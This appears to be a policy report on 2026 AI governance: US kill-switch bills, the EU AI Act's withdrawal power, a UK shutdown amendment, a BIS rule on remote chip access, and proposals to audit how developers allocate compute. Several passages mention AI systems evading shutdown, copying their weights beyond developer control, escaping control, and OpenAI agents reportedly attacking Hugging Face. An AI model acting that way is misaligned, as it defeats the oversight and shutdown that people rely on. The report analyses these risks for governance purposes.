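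A sudden shutdown could also disrupt hospitals, software companies and other businesses that depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports this concern among corporate customers. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, emphasises that companies would have to be able to throttle or suspend a system as well as shut it down. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, though the bill doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders. Some customers could manage with an older model, as Anthropic's customers did in June, but an older model from the same family might share the fault that caused the shutdown.

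Finally, a kill switch could give people a false sense of safety. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that no single button can turn off an AI system running on many computers, and that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. If a model copied its weights to machines outside its developer's control, the developer couldn't shut down that copy, and the bill wouldn't require the owner of those machines to do so.

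OpenAI's experience supports both sides of this argument. In July OpenAI overlooked a related model when it halted the Hugging Face prototype, and in September an automatic shutdown reportedly failed. A legal duty to build and maintain a reliable shutdown system might therefore help even a developer that wants to stop. But H.R. 9917 doesn't expressly require companies to test the system before an emergency, and it probably wouldn't apply to the unreleased models in these two cases.

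In a Politico report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a supporter of the bill argued that AI should keep advancing but people must remain able to control it. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, two groups that campaign for AI safeguards, also support the bill.

### Its chances in Congress

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu called it a "common sense idea" and wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. In November the committee announced four other bills on AI and cybersecurity, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The sponsor of one said it would help federal agencies switch off AI agents on their own networks, a much smaller power than the one Lieu proposes.

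The bill may have a better chance in the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both houses and that Moran will help lead a new House group on AI safety. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. But the bill will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. For that reason, the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

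### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act, which is already law, lets the European Commission ask the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act defines a provider as the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 93 therefore applies to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a cloud provider that only rents machines to them has no duties under it.

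Although the article uses the word "request", a developer that deliberately or negligently ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of fines at the highest rate under H.R. 9917.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the steps that could lead to such a request. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and can appoint independent experts to help. It may then discuss remedies with the developer. The article describes withdrawal or recall as the most extreme measure, for use after a breach of the Act or the discovery of a serious systemic risk.

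The article itself is less specific about when the Commission may request withdrawal. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition, so only the general requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate" applies. A developer could argue in court that the Commission must try milder measures first.

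Systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* defines it, comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market. It can involve actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission could therefore act on evidence of a dangerous ability, whereas DHS would have to wait for an incident.

Article 93 probably doesn't allow the Commission to stop training. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business. A developer can therefore comply with a restriction on making a model available by ending that supply, and continue to train the model or use it elsewhere. A request to reduce a risk might affect training indirectly if the only adequate remedy were to retrain a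 model already on sale. That would change how the developer trained the model, but wouldn't necessarily pause training.

The Commission may still know that a run is taking place. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold the example cluster would reach in about three days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission could prepare its evaluation during the rest of the run, but its clearest power to stop the model would begin only when the developer offered the model in the EU.

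If a model were already on sale, the Commission would direct its order to the developer, whether customers bought access directly or through Amazon. The developer would have to arrange for Amazon to stop selling the model in the EU. American customers could keep using it, possibly on the same machines.

### Proposals that could reach training

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on the same day as H.R. 9917, would create a much wider power. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no harm had yet occurred. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The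 model would have to contribute to the harm, for example by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control.

The bill is unclear about how early in a run the secretary could intervene. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the example cluster would reach after 29 days. Before then, the developer could argue that no frontier model existed. The secretary could answer that the bill also covers developers that have only "initiated the training" of such a model. The secretary could add that a power to suspend development would make little sense if it began only after development had finished.

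Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer would get a hearing at which Commerce would have to justify its order. Until Commerce issued a final order, the developer could challenge the provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. An order would apply to later versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs.

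Unlike H.R. 9917, the FRONTIER Act could affect companies that supply computing power. An order would bind anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. A cloud provider that knowingly kept a forbidden run going might fit that description and face a fine of up to $10 million a day. CoreWeave's contract allows it to suspend OpenAI's service if an order expressly requires the suspension, so it would help if Commerce named the supplier in the order.

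The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Had the bill been law, Commerce would have had difficulty using an export-control letter against Fable 5 for that reason, though it could have cited another, such as access by foreign intelligence services. These provisions could change, as Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte.

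The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it hosted, in an emergency. Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that no such power existed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). MPs debated the amendment two weeks later.

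Data-centre operators, including those whose sites were used for training, would have had to install the necessary equipment, set up a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. But the amendment covered only emergencies caused by a system already available to many people in Britain, or to essential services there, so a minister couldn't have closed a site solely because of an unreleased model. Closing a site for another reason would still have interrupted any training there.

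| | H.R. 9917 | Article 93 | FRONTIER Act | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary | European Commission | Commerce secretary | A minister |
| Who must act | Companies that offer the model | The developer | The developer and anyone knowingly helping it | Mainly the data-centre operator |
| Must harm or misbehaviour come first? | Yes | No | No | A security or operational failure must |
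| Can it stop pretraining? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, but perhaps not from the start | Only by closing the site |
| When the order ends | No fixed date | No fixed date | After 45 or 90 days, unless renewed | After a review and fixes |

Two other American bills would restrict developers even without an emergency. The American AI Security Act would generally delay a model's release for 30 to 60 days while the National Security Agency reviewed it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review applies to deployment, so the developer could presumably keep training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring, it would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks, so developers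 would have to stop even if nobody had found anything wrong with their models.

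## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, in force since 19 November 2026, regulates companies that supply AI chips to data centres outside the United States or operate them there. These companies need a licence to give customers from China, Macau and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes access to a large amount of computing power. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent anyone from getting round existing export controls by renting chips in a third country. H.R. 9917, by contrast, would place no duties on a company that only rents out machines.

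The rule restricts a customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese.

### From buying chips to renting them

Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they are "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether chips in a Malaysian data centre were "for" a Chinese company that rented them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips because data centres there could sell computing power to Chinese customers. Egan and Heim had pointed out this gap when they proposed identity checks in 2023.

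The Biden administration tried to control the spread of chips worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Eighteen allies could have bought unlimited quantities, while BIS would usually have refused exports to China and other embargoed countries. Every other country would have had a default allowance, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) puts at 790 million points on BIS's scale of computing power, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

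Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it, including the control on weights.

BIS issued guidance alongside the 2025 announcement. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that a cloud provider training models for Chinese companies might be contributing to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model with such uses could end up on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

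Congress considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, and penalise violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule ten months later.

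### The threshold of 12 million points

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in the 16-bit format, that is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The 8-bit format gives the same result, so TPP avoids the ambiguity about number formats in Biden's executive order and SB 1047.

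An operator adds up the TPP of all the chips that restricted companies can access, and needs a licence if this "aggregate TPP" exceeds 12,000,000. National Law Review uses a slightly more precise score of 15,832 for the H100. By its calculation, 758 H100s would cross the threshold, as would five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 newer chips.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would take over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and half a century to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

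| Training compute | Comparable to | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's threshold for high-impact capabilities | 386 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 | 2.1 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | The threshold in Biden's executive order | 10.6 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Roughly Grok 4 | 53 years |

A customer just below the threshold therefore can't train a frontier model in any useful time. It could still fine-tune an existing model, or run 94 copies of the largest Llama 3 model at one byte per weight. The rule generally doesn't distinguish between training and inference, so a restricted company that wants to serve many users from rented chips abroad faces the same limit as one that wants to train.

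The threshold is also simple to apply because it depends on how many chips a customer can use, which the operator knows from the order. The operator doesn't have to estimate utilisation or wait for chip-hours to accumulate. But few outsiders could check the operator's figures. 758 H100s draw about 1.3 megawatts by Epoch AI's method, far too little to stand out in satellite images of a large site.

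### Linked data centres

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Data centers are linked if their networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", as quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The link can be digital and doesn't require a dedicated cable.

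The published summaries differ on whether an operator has to add together the use of all its restricted customers. National Law Review quotes the rule as referring to access for "companies" in the plural, which suggests that ten restricted customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single company.

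A restricted company might still rent 757 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That could provide useful computing power for smaller projects, but the company would need 133 operators to assemble the example cluster of 100,000 chips, and training one model across that many operators would be very slow.

### What an operator has to check

Suppose a data centre in Japan has 2,000 H100s and wants to rent 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The 800 chips come to about 12.7 million points, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have been in Japan for years. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term in export law for a change within a foreign country. The operator needs the licence whether or not it took part in the original import. If it rented out 757 chips, it would stay just below the threshold.

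WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. The data centre in Japan would need the same licence even if it belonged to Amazon or Microsoft.

A company selling the operator more chips also needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre serving restricted companies above the threshold. Under export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The seller is expected to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and to be able to give BIS that information.

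If the data-centre operator won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve the doubt before delivering the chips. Even when it doesn't need a licence, it must tell the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

This arrangement gives operators a commercial reason to check their customers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the cloud provider would have answered to the government, which would have been hard to arrange with an operator in another country. BIS instead makes the seller responsible for asking, and an operator that doesn't cooperate may be unable to buy more American chips. BIS had already used a similar condition in January 2026, when it allowed limited chip sales to China but required the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

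The rule covers indirect access, but the checks may still miss a customer that hides its owners or rents through an intermediary. Katten advises operators to write contracts that prohibit resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate service. Without such rights, an operator that found a hidden Chinese owner might have to choose between breaching its contract and violating the rule.

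### Existing customers

Operators that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it generally refuses applications to sell advanced chips directly to restricted companies. Some customers may therefore keep their remote access. Others could finish their training runs before the deadline, since 3,250 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A customer that loses access can keep its checkpoints and may be able to continue training on chips in China.

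The threat of future restrictions should persuade an operator that expects to buy more Nvidia chips. It is less likely to persuade one that has all the chips it wants or can buy Chinese ones. BIS could also try to penalise a past violation, but it can't send someone to switch off a cluster in another country without that country's help.

### Exceptions that depend on what the chips are used for

The rule exempts computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products or a social network uses to select posts. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things to users. A system that generates new text, images or software doesn't qualify. The supplier must send BIS details of the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it has carried out.

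Katten points out that the exception has no time limit, but that according to the rule's introduction, operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

The exception would also be hard to police, especially on bare-metal machines. A customer could use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the provider would mostly have to rely on the customer's own account of how it used them.

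Another provision extends the rule to customers that aren't restricted themselves. According to Katten, it covers a customer that trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or provides models to such a company. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could pay an independent firm in Singapore to rent the chips, train a model and send back the weights.

The part about providing models could cover much more than that example. If providing a model includes selling access to a finished one, the rule might apply to an American developer that runs its model in a foreign data centre for Chinese companies' overseas offices. The rule would still not affect the developer's own training.

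### Can BIS regulate computing as a service?

The June order against Anthropic had already departed from BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice on cloud services. The same advice treated renting out computing power as a service outside BIS's regulations, and cloud companies relied on it for years. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed new authority from Congress.

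BIS can answer that the rule regulates chips, which are clearly subject to export controls. It has long required exporters to consider what a buyer will do with a product, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is one possible use of a chip. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because BIS can attach conditions to the export.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed. When an operator in Japan accepts a new customer, the user changes, but the chips stay in the same racks and belong to the same company. If a court decided that this wasn't a transfer, BIS could still restrict future deliveries to the operator, but it might not be able to require a licence for the service. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences for current services are supposed to lift.

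BIS also claims that part of the ban already existed, because the 2023 controls applied whenever a restricted company bought the chips for a data centre or remotely used more than half of the centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier projects "contestable", and National Law Review ridicules the idea that operators had been violating the ban since 2023 without being told about it.

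The words "for an entity" could plausibly cover a data centre built for one Chinese tenant. But in its guidance of May 2025, BIS warned mainly about weapons and military intelligence, which would be odd if it believed that serving such a tenant was already illegal. Its guidance of June 2026 didn't settle the matter either. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS confirmed that chips for restricted companies needed a licence, but added that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations didn't have to stop using their chips.

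The US government may have been divided over the November rule. BIS announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule could change after public comment closes on 19 January 2027.

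### Whose training the rule can stop

A government can evidently require an operator to refuse or stop serving a customer because of who the customer is. The operator only has to know who owns the customer and how many chips it rents. Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy on similar grounds in 2025.

The licence requirement doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A provider needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company that wants to simulate the weather, but an American company can train a model capable of major cyberattacks on 100,000 H100s in the same country without one. If OpenAI or Anthropic ignored its own safety rules during a training run abroad, BIS couldn't use the rule to stop the run.

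The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because the chips there haven't been exported and a "transfer (in-country)" can only take place in a foreign country. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore rent computing power in Texas that it couldn't rent in Malaysia without a licence. BIS's unfinished cloud rule of January 2024 would have required American providers to identify such a customer.

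A law to stop dangerous training could use the rule's TPP threshold, treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, as the rule does, and add the proof of compliance that Egan and Heim suggested. Congress would have to pass such a law before it could apply to American sites such as Abilene.

### Megaspeed and the supply of new chips

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, because BIS considers these countries likely places for smuggling or resale to prohibited users. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS has threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

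Four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American and Singaporean investigations were continuing when Liang (2026) reported the listing in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

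According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by US export controls, and BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial". It will presumably refuse most of them. The listing doesn't order Megaspeed to switch off chips it already owns, but it could make them harder to keep running, because large clusters regularly need spare parts and software updates.

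Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made products containing American technology. That could matter a great deal, because Nvidia's chips are largely made in Taiwan. A BIS spokesperson replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, about 17 months before the government blacklisted it. A chip supplier can therefore limit an operator's growth without waiting for a government order, although an official inquiry seems to have prompted Nvidia's decision.

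Nvidia tried to limit remote access shortly before BIS did. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in early November Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. If that share is measured in chips, an operator with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese customers. Under the BIS rule, it can rent those customers at most 757 without a licence.

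## Proposals to verify how developers divide their computing power

The November rule doesn't restrict how American developers use their own chips. During 2026, the heads of several of those developers publicly supported slowing AI development. If a company says it has slowed down, outsiders have little means of checking. Anthropic said in June that a pause would need a credible way to show that the leading laboratories had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Two publications from November 2026 propose a way to do this, in which developers would report how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other work, and independent auditors would check the reports.

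### The calls to slow down

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It did not ask for a slowdown. A day later, it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

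In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

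Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His suggestion would restrict deployment but not training.

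President Trump refused to slow the industry down, and in late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The White House did reach a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that, in Amodei's view, recommends steps similar to his first one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day wait. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The summer's pauses, however, mainly affected reinforcement learning.

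### Slowing and halting

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In his second essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, treats a halt as the simplest form of pacing. Its August paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, describes four rules the US government could impose.

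| Rule | Effect on frontier training | What an auditor would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| All compute must serve outside customers | Stops | That no chip does anything else |
| At least 70 per cent must serve customers and 25 per cent must go to published safety research | Continues on up to 5 per cent | Both shares, and that the safety research is published |
| Only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | Continues | Which models staff and agents use for research |
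| The company's estimated risk must stay below a limit | Continues while the risk is low enough | How dangerous the company's work is |

The second rule would nearly halt the largest runs. A company with a million H100s, about the capacity of the Abilene campus, could use 50,000 of them for research that makes models more capable. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take those chips about 293 days. That is probably too long to make economic sense, and the run would leave no chips for experiments. But the AI Futures Project assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on capability research would.

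### Recording what every chip does

Lifland (2026) proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies start by reporting how they use their chips. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how this could work in four steps.

First, the developer records every job in a database, with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the entry also lists the owner, the code and datasets, and any AI agent that started the job or was started by it. For a customer's request, the entry lists the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the developer later trained on the exchange. It also includes the text unless the developer has promised not to keep it.

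Second, the developer converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs into categories. If a newer chip does 2.5 times as much work as an H100, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,500 H100-hours. The ratio affects the reported shares whenever research and customer jobs run on different chips. Suppose research takes 50 million hours on the newer chips while customers take 150 million hours on H100s. Research then accounts for 45 per cent of the total at a ratio of 2.5, but 40 per cent at a ratio of 2. Dean and Larsen therefore want developers to publish their ratios.

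AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the computing power into categories. Capability research includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Examples are training, experiments with algorithms, preparing data, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. Machines that generate attempts for reinforcement learning would therefore usually count as capability research, although they perform inference. The other categories include serving customers, checking for misuse, research with little effect on capabilities, and idle chips, such as spares and new racks not yet in use.

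Third, the developer publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it didn't count as capability research, chosen at random, with projects that use more compute more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that group actually went to capability research, 30 draws would have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one such project. If the true figure were 2 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise from the company's description that the project was capability research.

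Dean and Larsen want false reports about how developers divide their computing power to have legal consequences. Developers could first include the figures in the safety plans they publish under California's SB 53. Later, they would include them in financial disclosures, or a regulator would require the figures directly. Dean and Larsen expect the legal risk to make chief executives and boards check their companies' figures more carefully.

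Fourth, an independent auditor verifies the report. According to Lifland, the auditor must confirm both that the machines it can see did what the developer claims and that the developer isn't using other machines that the auditor can't see.

### What a 20 per cent limit would do

In Dean and Larsen's example, a developer without any limit uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research and 19 per cent to serve customers. It uses 4 per cent to check for misuse and 4 per cent for other research, and leaves 7 per cent idle. It uses the remaining 2 per cent to serve customers whose exchanges it then trains on. Dean and Larsen apparently add this to capability research, for a total of 66 per cent. With pacing, capability research falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent.

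Training would slow down but continue. If the company with a million H100s put its whole research share into one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would take about 73 days with a 20 per cent share, compared with 22 days with a 66 per cent share.

A percentage limit loosens as a company's total compute grows. A developer that increased its compute 3.3 times could do as much capability research with 20 per cent of it as it had done with 66 per cent before. Such an increase would take about a year at the rate OpenAI's power capacity grew in 2024 and 2025. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research, which wouldn't loosen as the company grew. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant percentage also gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, whereas time would be more valuable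 later, when the risks are greater and AI could help with safety research.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. With additional measures, they estimate, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The effect on a 20 per cent limit depends on what that 6 per cent is a share of:

- If it is 6 per cent of the company's total compute, a developer that reported 20 per cent might really be using 26 per cent, which is 30 per cent more than the limit allows. A regulator that wanted to be sure of 20 per cent would have to set the reported limit at 14.
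- If it is 6 per cent of the compute reported as something other than capability research, the true figure could be 24.8 per cent.
- If it is 6 per cent of the reported capability research, the true figure would be at most 21.2 per cent.

Even the largest of these errors would leave research far below 66 per cent, so the disclosure could verify a substantial slowdown. It would work less well for verifying a halt, because for a company with a million H100s, 6 per cent of total compute is 60,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 49 days.

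### Why other rules would need similar records

Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching the chips off would need verified records of this kind, because a company could break the rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. If developers needed approval before large training runs, for example, an inspector would have to know that none of their data centres was running an unapproved one. A rule that only required safeguards would raise the same problem, because a company that failed to introduce them would have to stop or limit some activity, and somebody would have to verify that it had.

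To verify Anthropic's 14-day wait, an auditor would have to identify every machine running the new model and know what the model was doing on each. Anthropic exempts safety work from the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so the auditor would also have to distinguish safety research from other research.

The delay to Anthropic's pretraining would be easier to check, because a job of that size would stand out in the records. But Lifland warns that delaying only training runs leads to a "software overhang", in which researchers keep improving their algorithms and methods without using them in a new model. The run Anthropic starts in January may therefore produce a better model than one started in November would have. The unused improvements could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumed, or a competitor could steal them. To prevent this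 build-up, a government would have to limit research compute as well.

Lifland describes his confidence in these arguments as medium. He is most convincing about the need to account for every chip. Some rules would require auditors to classify far fewer jobs. For example, if all compute had to serve customers, an auditor wouldn't have to decide which research improved capabilities, because no research would be allowed.

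### What suppliers could confirm

The developer writes the database, so it could falsify its entries. An auditor could check the total against the billing records that Heim and colleagues found cloud providers already keep.

Suppose a developer rents 500,000 H100s from several suppliers. Over two weeks, those chips provide 168 million chip-hours. If the developer's database records only 151 million, the equivalent of about 50,000 chips is unaccounted for, and the auditor can ask what they were used for.

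An auditor would need the bills from all of a developer's computing suppliers. Anthropic uses its own software to distribute work among its suppliers' chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, so no single supplier can calculate Anthropic's total computing use. Suppliers may also need the developer's permission to share what they know, as CoreWeave generally needs OpenAI's under their contract.

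Data-centre operators could provide electricity readings, which would show whether a large hall that the developer had reported as idle was running at full power. Smaller discrepancies would be difficult to find. By Epoch AI's method, 500,000 working H100s need about 640 megawatts, and 7 per cent of them need about 45 megawatts. Ordinary variation in the other chips' workload could hide a difference of that size.

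Bills and power readings do not show whether an experiment tests a safety method or a better training algorithm, or whether the developer will later train on its customers' conversations. The suppliers in Dean and Larsen's example could help confirm the developer's total computing power, but they could not confirm that only 20 per cent of it went to capability research. To check that, an auditor would need to examine the developer's code and records and talk to its staff. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee and protecting whistleblowers.

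The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on scientific methods, lists both the amount of compute and its allocation among the things that inspectors can verify now or soon. Suppliers' records make that plausible for the amount, at least when the developer rents its machines. Google and SpaceXAI own most of theirs, so an auditor would have to rely on chip deliveries, electricity meters and inspections. Allocation is harder to verify whether the machines are rented or owned. Governments that distrust each other would probably also want technical proof, for example that a cluster performs only inference, which is one of the claims in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

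### Trade secrets and safety research

An auditor with employee-level access would see code, data and plans that a competitor would want. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for some of the auditing, because a company can erase their memories afterwards. Human auditors from METR have already had employee-level access at Anthropic.

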